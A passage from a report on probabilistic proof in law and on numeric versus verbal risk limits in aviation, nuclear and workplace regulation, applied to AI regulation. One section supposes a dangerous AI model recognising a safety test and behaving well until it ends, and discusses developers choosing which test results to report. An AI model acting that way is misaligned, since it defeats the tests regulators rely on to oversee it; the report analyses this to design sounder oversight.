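| How common the print is | Prior of 1% | Prior of 25% | Prior of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 people | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 people | 9% | 77% | 97% |
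| 1 in 1,000 people | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

This avoids the main error in *Collins*, because jurors no longer treat the rarity of the print as the chance of innocence. A juror with almost no other reason to suspect the boyfriend would see that a fairly common print proves very little.

### What the calculation leaves out

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, published the best-known reply a year later. He had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk, though he did not disclose this until 2004. He spends most of the article arguing against mathematical evidence, because he thinks people who can quantify some of the evidence neglect the rest.

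Tribe's best example is the palm-print calculation. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that a guilty man always leaves a matching print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. Tribe objected that a guilty man might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and that the real killer might frame an innocent man. He put both chances at 10% for illustration. The boyfriend's print then appears in 900 of the 1,000 cases in which he is guilty and in about 303 of the 3,000 in which he is innocent, including 300 in which he was framed. The probability of guilt falls from 99.7% to 75%.

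Tribe saw no good way to fix this at a trial. Jurors have no evidence about the chance of a frame-up, so they would have to either invent a figure or hear 99.7% and remember that it was too high by an unknown amount. He concluded that putting numbers on part of the evidence may cause more mistakes than putting numbers on none of it.

An obvious reply is that Tribe used Bayes' rule to find the error. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed this out to him before publication. Tribe agreed that the mathematics was useful for showing where a calculation goes wrong, but he objected to its formal use in front of a jury.

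Finkelstein and Fairley also answered the worry that figures overwhelm jurors. They argued that without Bayes' rule, jurors may give too much weight to an impressive figure such as one in a thousand, and that the rule shows when the figure deserves little. In their informal survey, most people estimated a lower probability of guilt than the rule would have produced, which means they had given the statistic too little weight. David Faigman and A. J. Baglioni found the same tendency among mock jurors in 1988. Lariviere's participants often refused to follow a stated probability, which is also evidence against the idea that numbers overpower people.

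Jurors may still handle technical evidence poorly. In an experiment on fingerprint testimony, Kadane and Koehler found that cross-examination meant to expose weaknesses in the evidence had no effect on how people valued it. This weakens the case for relying on the other side's lawyer to point out what a calculation omits. Tribe's claim that jurors will be dazzled by numbers has rather weak support. His point about omissions is stronger, since the 99.7% figure was wrong however much weight a juror gave it.

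### Starting points and the presumption of innocence

A juror who uses Bayes' rule has to choose a prior, and Tribe thought any honest choice would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Prosecutors don't pick defendants at random, so a realistic juror would start with a substantial probability of guilt, based partly on evidence the police must have had. The juror would count that evidence twice if it came up at trial, and would have used it even if the law excluded it. Tribe also valued the presumption as a way for the public to treat an accused person with respect, which is hard to do while openly putting the probability of his guilt at 60% before he has spoken.

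A court could instruct jurors to start with a very low prior probability of guilt, as though the police had picked the defendant at random from the population. Tribe showed that this can make conviction practically impossible. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent raises a prior of 50% to 99.9%. But it raises a prior of 1 in 200 million, roughly the US population at the time, only to about 1 in 200,000.

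Abrams, in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, proposes instead that jurors acquit if any reasonable starting point would leave a doubt about guilt once they have taken the evidence into account. They wouldn't rely on a single prior, whether their own or one the judge gives them. This keeps Bayes' rule and takes the choice of prior seriously, but jurors still have to decide which starting points are reasonable.

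### Announcing how many innocent people to convict

Tribe's main objection to a numeric standard of proof is that the state would openly accept a known chance of convicting an innocent person. If jurors may convict when they are 95% sure of guilt, that chance is 1 in 20. Tribe accepted that every system convicts some innocent people, but he thought it matters whether a jury tries to avoid all mistakes and sometimes fails, or convicts while acknowledging a doubt it has measured. The prosecutor in *Collins* had invited the jury to convict despite a measured doubt. He called proof beyond a reasonable doubt "hackneyed" and "trite", and argued that life would be intolerable unless juries took the risk of occasionally convicting an innocent person.

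The usual reply is that words accept the same risk and hide it. A standard of proof, as Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, strikes a balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, whether or not anyone states the terms. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, gives a formula that some theorists use to make the balance explicit:

standard of proof = 1 ÷ (1 + cost of acquitting a guilty person ÷ cost of convicting an innocent one)

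The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold for conviction of 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%. That is close to the average threshold judges report in surveys.

Vague words can harm defendants too. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an argument by Saunders (2005) that the constitutional right to equal treatment requires a number, because two juries could hear the same facts and reach different verdicts only because they interpreted the standard differently. When he surveyed 130 college-educated businesspeople, their figures for "beyond a reasonable doubt" ranged from 50% to 99.9%.

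Tribe conceded that candour about error might create pressure for reform, but he did not think a formula like this one could produce the right standard. In his example of an earlier version, plausible-looking preferences led to a rule that jurors should convict whenever the probability of guilt was above 4/7, or 57%. He pointed out that the preferences themselves depend on the rule, since convicting an innocent person on a 57% probability of guilt seems worse than convicting one whose guilt looked almost certain. The formula also leaves out how many innocent people the police bring to trial, so no one can use it to work out how many would be convicted.

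Another reason Ross rejects the formula is that it may set a lower standard of proof for terrorism than for petty theft, because releasing a terrorist by mistake can do great harm. He would demand more proof when the punishment is harsher.

### The gatecrashers

Philosophers have added an objection, known as the proof paradox, that applies to any numeric standard short of certainty, however the state chose it. In the version Abrams uses, 10,000 people attend a show for which the organisers sold only one ticket. The other 9,999 broke in. Police arrest someone from the crowd and know nothing else about them. The probability that this person broke in is 99.99%, well above the 90% or so that judges on average require for a conviction, yet convicting on that basis alone seems plainly wrong. If that were enough, the state could convict all 10,000, including the one who paid. A higher threshold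 doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a larger crowd.

Tribe discusses a similar civil case, in which a blue bus injures someone and the defendant owns four-fifths of the blue buses in town. He gives practical reasons for not letting the plaintiff win on that statistic alone. A plaintiff who offers no other evidence has probably either not looked for any or found some that was unfavorable. And if the statistic were enough, the company would have to pay for every unexplained blue-bus accident, including the fifth that its competitors cause, however carefully its drivers drove.

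That explanation works less well for the gatecrashers, where there may be no better evidence to find. Many philosophers conclude that proof needs evidence connected to the particular person, such as testimony from a guard who saw him climb the fence, even though a guard may be wrong more often than 1 time in 10,000. Others still defend probability thresholds. Abrams takes a middle position: jurors can weigh evidence with probabilities, but no particular probability is enough for a conviction. The paradox shows at least that a high probability may not be enough for proof, but it doesn't settle whether proof requires one.

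### What judges have said

The Supreme Court's best-known refusal to use percentages came in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). Police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none admitted owning it. The Court upheld Pringle's arrest. In a passage that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* quotes, it explained that nobody can quantify probable cause "because it deals with probabilities and depends on the totality of the circumstances". The first reason is odd, since percentages express probabilities. The second is better, because police meet too many combinations of facts for a court to calculate a probability for each, but a court could still say roughly how sure police should be. Saying so would have been uncomfortable in *Pringle*, where a judge who thought that exactly one of the men owned the drugs might have started from one in three.

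Judge Richard Posner, in a separate opinion in *United States v. Hall* (1988), accepted that numerical probabilities help investors, gamblers and scientists, but doubted that they would help a jury deliberate. Judge Weinstein, who had put a percentage on the standard of proof in *Fatico*, remained the exception. In *United States v. Copeland* (2005), he had to decide whether an immigrant had been denied a "reasonable probability" of avoiding deportation, and he took that to mean a chance of about 20%. Anyone who assumed that "probability" meant more likely than not could see that Weinstein disagreed, and could appeal on that point.

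The law professor Orin Kerr has a more practical argument against quantifying probable cause. A judge who considers a search warrant hears only from the police, who choose what to include. An experienced judge may sense that something is missing. Suppose the police say that an informant who is right 60% of the time saw drugs in a house. The judge might wonder why they never mention watching the house themselves, an obvious next step. Kerr expects that a judge with a numeric threshold would focus on the 60% and forget to ask. A careful judge could lower the figure to allow for what is missing, but only after noticing the gap, which Kerr thinks numbers make less likely.

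### Objections that weaken for AI

A limit on AI risk would usually apply to what a model might do in future, and specialists would often apply it. Tribe excluded much of this from his criticism. He was concerned with proof of what happened on a particular occasion, and set aside cases where the legal issue is the likely effects of some process. He also allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time could learn not to give numbers too much weight, and that accuracy might matter more than ritual in highly technical disputes.

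Of the courts' reasons for resisting numbers, the presumption of innocence applies least to AI regulation. A regulator does not wrong a new model by suspecting that it is dangerous, and can fairly ask the developer to show that it isn't. The presumption would apply if the government prosecuted a developer for breaking the rules, but that would be an ordinary trial about a past act.

Ross's worry about terrorism also largely disappears when a developer has to prove safety. In a criminal trial, the arithmetic seems to justify weaker proof against the accused when the crime is more dangerous, but here it requires stronger proof as the possible harm grows. If approving a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the regulator would need to be about 99.9% sure that the model is safe. This may burden the developer, but it does not punish anyone for a crime they may not have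 committed.

Regulators can also use statistics about a class of models more freely than a court can use statistics about a crowd. It would be reasonable to require extra safeguards for every model above a certain size because most such models are dangerous, even if a few are harmless. But Tribe's argument about the blue buses still applies to developers. If a company could win approval by pointing out that no earlier model had caused a catastrophe, it would have little reason to pay for tests of its new one.

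These points apply only if specialists decide. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would decide without deferring to them. There would be no jury to confuse, but a judge with no technical training could have as much trouble with the numbers as the lawyers in *Collins* did.

### Objections that survive

Specialists also overlook what they cannot count. Finkelstein and Fairley, a lawyer and a statistician, had ample time to write their law review article, yet they did not consider that a murderer might wear gloves. An AI developer that can estimate deaths from a biological attack but not the damage from mass surveillance may likewise produce a risk figure that covers only the attack. Unlike a jury, though, a regulator can publish the calculation and give critics several months to look for omissions.

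Tribe's objection to announcing an accepted rate of error still applies to AI regulation, though less strongly. A limit of one in a million would not single out any particular person as someone the state is willing to sacrifice, and Tribe thought such announcements less damaging in a general rule than in the trial of one defendant. But the government would still be accepting a chance of mass death on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and explicit trade-offs of this kind tend to make the public angry.

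He also saw an advantage in vague principles, because people can agree on them without agreeing about the details and can reinterpret them as they learn more. This flexibility is attractive for a technology that changes every few months. But the advantage is smaller if an agency can revise a number quickly, and vague principles also bring the disagreement between judges that surveys have found.

His complaint that a standard of proof does not specify the number of mistakes applies equally to AI. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 5% of the models that break the limit. If developers submit 10 such models, there is about a 40% chance that the regulator approves at least one. If they submit 500, the regulator can expect to approve 25. If the law states only the 5%, the public cannot tell these situations apart.

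### Objections that grow stronger

The errors in *Collins* would be easier to make with AI. A developer might say that each of its three safeguards fails 1 time in 100, so all three fail together 1 time in a million. That is true only if the failures are independent. If any attacker who can get past the first safeguard can also get past the others, the correct figure is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. The individual figures may also be harder to check. Someone could have counted yellow cars in Los Angeles, but a developer with a new safeguard may have no record of how it performs against determined attackers.

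Tribe's points about priors and frame-ups are more serious too, and they reinforce each other. Suppose safe models always pass a test and dangerous models pass by luck only 1 time in 1,000. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous should lower this to about 1 in 9,000 when the model passes. But if there is also a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well until it was over, the official should lower the estimate only to about 1 in 90. The possibility of deception limits what the test can prove, as the possibility of a frame-up did for the palm print, and making the test stricter in other ways barely helps.

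A second official whose estimate began at 1 in 1,000 would end near 1 in 10,000 after the same result. The two officials' estimates would start a hundredfold apart and end slightly further apart, so the evidence would not reduce their disagreement. In the palm-print case, by contrast, jurors who began at 25% and at 75% both ended above 99%.

To handle this, a regulator could draw on Abrams's account of reasonable doubt and require a model to stay within the limit under every reasonable starting assumption, not only the developer's. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the model in this example would fail, because the first official's starting assumption of 10% was reasonable and led to an estimate above the limit. The limit would be a number, but the standard of proof would depend on judging which assumptions are reasonable.

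Kerr's argument may matter most. The developer of a model usually runs or commissions the tests and chooses what to report, much as the police do when they apply for a warrant. METR found the important gaps in Anthropic's evidence on automated research by asking how the company had surveyed its staff. A risk figure would not have revealed those gaps. An official with a numeric limit might check only that the developer's estimate falls below it. To prevent this, a law could require developers to list the tests they did not run and let officials refuse approval if the omissions are serious.

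## What happened when other safety regulators used words, numbers or both?

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and workplaces have had decades to try words and numbers. Most now use both, usually because a legislature or agency first imposed a duty in words and somebody later had to decide how much risk that duty allowed.

### "Extremely improbable" in aviation

Since 1970 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has required any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". The regulation gives no probability. The figure of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from the agency's advisory circulars on the rule, a series that began with *AC 25.1309-1* (1982). A circular describes one acceptable way to comply. Manufacturers may propose others, but following the circular is the surest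 way to get approval.

Engineers derived the figure from accident records. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight-hours in the 1970s, and perhaps a tenth of them involved the aircraft's own systems. That is four per 10 million hours, and the engineers aimed for fewer than one. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can be allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight-hours. The 100 is an assumption, and an aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended accident rate.

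Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so manufacturers combine the failure rates of parts instead. If a control system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and an independent backup has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in a billion. This kind of multiplication went wrong in *Collins*, and the FAA guards against the same mistake in two ways. It requires designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. Its latest circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also has a section on justifying the assumptions, data and methods behind a calculation.

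Whether the limit applies also depends on how the manufacturer classifies a failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. It chose that rating partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the many alerts that a faulty sensor set off at once.

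Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but the numerical limit cannot have been the main reason. If aircraft systems caused only a tenth of accidents, preventing all of those would have cut the accident rate from 4 per million hours to 3.6. Much of the rest of the improvement came from better pilot training, collision and terrain warnings, weather radar and crash investigations.

### "Adequate protection" from reactors

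The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Congress did not define the phrase and left the regulator to decide what it meant in practice. In the early decades nobody could calculate the probability of a reactor accident, so officials made pessimistic assumptions about what might go wrong and required several layers of protection.

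The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, proposed the first full set of numerical goals in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. For each risk, it set one level that would be unacceptable and a lower one to aim for. Operators would also have to make further improvements that cost up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death.

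The NRC's final policy, in 1986, was simpler and used both words and numbers. It said that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on any individual, and that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. These limits come to about 1 in 2 million per year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The commissioners added that a plant exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily be imposing a "significant" risk, so the number did not fully define the words.

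The number did not bind operators either. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners called a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe damage to a reactor's core a "very useful" benchmark, but decided that the uncertainties were too large to make such numbers licensing requirements. They would judge adequate protection plant by plant, and use the safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. However, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that the NRC requires operators to show that the probability is below that figure.

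Another of the NRC's numbers failed because of the term it applied to. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but left "large release" undefined. The staff spent years on a definition and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% goals it was meant to serve, so the NRC gave up. American AI laws have the reverse problem, because they define the harm with a number but its probability with an adjective.

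The benchmarks have had more effect on what the NRC can demand from existing plants. To require an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC must find a "substantial increase" in safety that justifies the cost. It has never set a threshold for "substantial", but its staff treat a reduction of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly probability of core damage as clearly substantial. The NRC has said that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", but the policy shaped these decisions. A numerical goal can therefore limit what a regulator demands of companies as well as protect the public.

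We cannot tell from the safety record whether the goals worked. American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1986 without a meltdown. If the yearly probability of a meltdown had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor, the chance of such a record would have been 67%. If the probability had been three times that, the chance would still have been 30%. The NRC also found in 1990 that the plants it sampled were already comfortably within the health goals, so meeting them may have required little change.

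### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and, where feasible, to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for safety assessments. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026. The order could not change the phrase "adequate protection", because it is in the statute, and not all the changes to the rules under the statute have been towards numbers.

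Part 53, a set of rules for new kinds of reactor that the NRC published in March 2026, makes the 0.1% goals optional. Each applicant proposes its own overall measure of risk and a target for it. In the public consultation, one person asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk, and several companies and industry groups complained that they could not predict which measures officials would accept. The NRC (2026) replied that applicants needed flexibility, partly because "core damage" may have no useful meaning for a reactor that runs on molten salt. It added that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". Part 53 does set a fixed limit on the radiation dose that people near the plant could receive in certain accidents, but it attaches no probability to that limit. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) gives the limit as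 25 rem over two hours.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed regulating everyday radiation exposure by numbers alone. Hospitals, laboratories and nuclear plants must keep exposures below fixed dose limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a test similar to Britain's ALARP. The proposal would abolish ALARA and keep the dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying, "We're just removing the ambiguity."

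The proposal would also remove the duty under ALARA to consider lowering doses that are already within the limit. If a worker receives a fifth of the permitted dose and a cheap shield would halve it, ALARA requires the employer to consider the shield, while the dose limit alone does not. The NRC would replace ALARA with precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit, and it expects these and existing industry habits to keep exposures down. That may be right for established plants, whose staff have worked under ALARA for decades, but it is less certain for new companies without those habits.

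A third proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, responds most directly to the order's demand for definite thresholds. It would define in the regulations which accidents a reactor's designers must plan for, but put the numerical cut-offs in separate, non-binding guidance.

Much of this was still unfinished in the autumn. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order came in late October and let applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the committee that had drafted the first safety goals. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America,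 2026).

### ALARP in Britain and fixed limits in the Netherlands

British judges gave ALARP its meaning before anyone attached numbers to it. Its test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around a similar phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer prosecuted under the act must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

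The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, added numbers in 1988, after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear plant asked it to explain which risks it considered tolerable. Its limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are guidance, and courts still decide cases on the wording of the law. Behrens and Özcan observe that numerical thresholds matter less in Britain than in the United States or France, and that the nuclear regulator must judge each plant individually.

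Applying the verbal test often involves arithmetic, though. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing someone and will run for another 20 years. A guard that removes the danger would prevent 0.02 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £40,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer must install the guard at any price up to £120,000. The act doesn't specify the £2 million or the factor of three, so someone has to choose both.

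The European Commission challenged the British wording, arguing that European workplace safety law did not allow employers to use cost as a defence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not shown that the wording fell short of what the law required.

The Netherlands put a numerical limit in binding law. Under a 2004 decree, a local authority could not allow a new home where a person who stayed there all year would have more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed by an accident at a nearby chemical plant. In Britain, a plant that exposes a neighbour to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 complies with the law if the cost of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Dutch decree prohibited new homes at that level of risk, whatever further precautions would cost.

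A binding number needs an agreed method of calculation, because different computer models can put the 1-in-a-million risk line in different places around the same plant. The Dutch government therefore prescribed the software and a manual of assumptions. This stops a company from choosing a model because it gives a favourable result, but any error in the official model affects every plant in the country.

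The Dutch were more flexible about disasters. Their guideline was 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents killing at least 10 people and 1 in 10 million for those killing at least 100. An accident ten times as deadly therefore had to be a hundred times less likely. But local authorities could exceed the guideline if they explained why. Since 2024 a planning law has kept the limit for individuals and relied mainly on mapped danger zones for large accidents. The strictly binding number covered the risk to one person at one address, while officials used their judgement about the risk of mass death, which is the main concern with frontier AI.

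It is hard to say which country's approach saved more lives. Workplace deaths in Britain have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1974, but coal mining and heavy industry have also shrunk. The Dutch tightened their rules after a fireworks store in Enschede exploded in 2000, killing 23 people. The store held more powerful fireworks than its licence allowed, and a limit on calculated risk doesn't work if the calculation isn't based on what is actually stored.

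### "Significant risk" and the benzene case

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia. OSHA reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the limit.

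Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, read into the law a requirement that OSHA first show a "significant risk". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He insisted that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

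The two examples are a factor of a million apart, and Stevens left the agency to judge the risks in between. He also did not specify a time period. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a 45-year working life, or about 1 in 45,000 per year, as its guide. The working threshold for American workplaces therefore comes from an illustration in a judge's opinion, which neither Congress nor the Court had adopted as a rule.

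OSHA reissued the benzene limit in 1987, again at 1 part per million. This time it included an estimate that exposure over a working life would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 at the new one. The estimate made the rule defensible in court but did not change the limit. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during the delay, from 1978 to 1987, would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths.

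The requirement slowed other rules too. In 1989 OSHA set limits for 428 substances at once, and in 1992 a federal appeals court threw them out, largely because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance. OSHA had to produce the numbers itself, whereas in aviation the manufacturer has to, so missing data delays the aircraft rather than the safety rule.

### Two failures of numbers

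In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the first thorough estimate of nuclear risk, the Reactor Safety Study, for the NRC. The study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, and it said the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall estimate of accident risk reliable.

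The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with an equipment fault, followed by a small leak that the operators misunderstood. The Rasmussen study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of danger, so it had been useful for finding weak points even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable. That May, the NRC's advisers drew a similar distinction when they recommended numerical goals as "yardsticks" but accepted that engineering judgement would often have to decide.

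The other failure was at NASA. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

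The space shuttle flew 135 times, and two shuttles were lost. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The managers' figure did not come from flight records or from a calculation that engineers could check, and nobody had made the two groups reconcile their estimates.

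Feynman found a similar problem with the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA described this as a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not expected the seals to burn at all, so the damage was evidence that they did not understand the joint. Verbal labels worked no better. NASA had put the joint in its most critical category, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle, but managers repeatedly waived the resulting restrictions.

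### A duty in the law and a number in guidance

| Regulator | Binding words | Number | Source of the number | Does the number bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | "extremely improbable" | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Advisory circular | No, though manufacturers normally use it |
| NRC | "adequate protection" | 0.1% of other risks | Policy statement | No |
| British safety regulators | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year | Guidance | No |
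| Dutch government | None needed for the individual limit | 1 in a million per year | Decree | Yes, for new homes |
| OSHA | "significant risk" | 1 in 1,000 per working life | Example in a court opinion | No, though OSHA uses it as a guide |

In four of these five cases, the binding standard is verbal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes verbal risk thresholds as very uncommon in regulation, which is fair for the guidance engineers work from but not for these binding standards.

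The arrangement has practical advantages. It keeps the flexibility that Tribe valued in vague principles, and experts can revise a number in guidance without a new law. A company with an unusual design can argue for another way to comply, as the makers of molten-salt reactors now do. If a calculation turns out to be wrong, as in 1979, the legal duty still applies. The disadvantages are that unelected officials choose the number, often with little public attention, and that a company that follows the guidance may still not know whether a court would find it had met the duty.

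### What these regulators had that AI regulators lack

The aviation figure started from a count of accidents over millions of flight-hours, and OSHA's estimates came from workers whose exposure and deaths researchers had tracked for years. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Regulators could still propose a number, as American officials did in 1973 when they suggested one in a million for serious reactor accidents, although commercial reactors had little operating history. But in 1990, after much more experience, the NRC still thought its estimates were too uncertain to base binding rules on.

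The designs these regulators assessed were also stable. An airliner flies for decades in much the same form, and its manufacturer needs approval for significant changes, so experience with one aircraft is evidence about the next. AI developers replace their models every few months, and users connect them to new tools between releases. Nuclear regulators had a mild version of this problem with molten-salt reactors, because their main benchmark had no clear meaning for the new design.

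Engineers could divide an aircraft or a reactor into parts such as pumps, valves and sensors, measure how often each one failed and combine the results. A frontier model does not have parts like these, and a single attacker may get past several of its safeguards. Attackers are also hard to account for in numerical limits on nuclear risk, and the NRC's safety goals exclude sabotage. An AI limit with the same exclusion would omit bioterrorism and most cyberattacks.

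The FAA does not ask aircraft manufacturers to calculate a failure probability for software, because testing cannot show how many errors remain in it. Instead, it asks them to follow stricter design and checking procedures the more harm a software error could do. The one in a billion limit still applies to the aircraft's systems, but the FAA judges software, the part most like an AI model, by how carefully people built it.

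## If AI law set a number, how would it be chosen?

Without a record of AI catastrophes, a legislature could work out a limit from the consequences of being wrong, borrow one from another industry, or ask people what they would accept. These methods give limits that differ by factors of thousands or more.

### From the costs of error to a limit

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan published the formula that turns Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio into a 91% standard of proof. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* sets out his reasoning. A jury can make the mistake of freeing a guilty person or of punishing an innocent one. If P is the probability of guilt, the expected harm of acquitting is P times the harm of the first mistake, and the expected harm of convicting is (1 − P) times the harm of the second. The jury should convict when acquitting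 has the higher expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that if the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, this happens whenever P is above 50%.

The same method gives a limit for AI. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model if all goes well, H the harm if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of the catastrophe. Releasing the model has an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. The benefit is larger when

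p < B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, the limit on its probability is about 1 in 10,000. This limit would apply to a model that would save 1,000 lives through better medicine but might cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Someone who expects the model to save 10,000 lives would set the limit at about 1 in 1,000. When the harm is much larger than the benefit, a tenfold error in estimating either one changes the limit by a factor of ten.

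In this version, the only alternative is never to release the model. Often the developer could wait, and then B should include only what people would lose through the delay. Suppose the model would save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, but six more months of work would remove the danger. B is then 500 lives instead of 10,000, so the highest risk that could justify an immediate release falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000.

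### Would a courtroom standard be strict enough?

A law could require developers to prove "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a model is safe. Judges, on average, equate that standard with a probability of about 90%, so a regulator who did the same could approve a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe. If "unsafe" means that the model will cause a catastrophe, the formula supports approval at a 10% chance only when the catastrophe is at most nine times as bad as the benefits are good.

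Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-10 risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yet the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly up to 2030. A catastrophe there means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A regulator who shared that forecast and applied the courtroom standard to AI as a whole could narrowly approve it.

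The answer changes if "safe" already means "below a numeric threshold". Suppose a model counts as safe if its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is less than 1 in 10,000. The 10% of doubt is then about whether the model exceeds that limit, and the danger depends on how far it might exceed it. If an unsafe model's yearly chance would be 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is at most about 1 in 5,300. If it would be 1 in 10, the overall chance is about 1 in 100, and the regulator would need to be 99.9% sure the model is safe to bring that down to 1 in 5,000.

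The standard "beyond a reasonable doubt" might be enough for a technology that can only turn out somewhat worse than expected, but it is too weak for a model that its developer may have badly misunderstood.

### Reasonable care as arithmetic

Negligence law has its own formula, which gives an algebraic meaning to "reasonable care" without fixing a number. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American appeals court considered a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

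burden of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Britain's ALARP test is stricter, requiring a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If that means more than three times the benefit, the developer would have to pay up to $300 million a year for the same safeguard.

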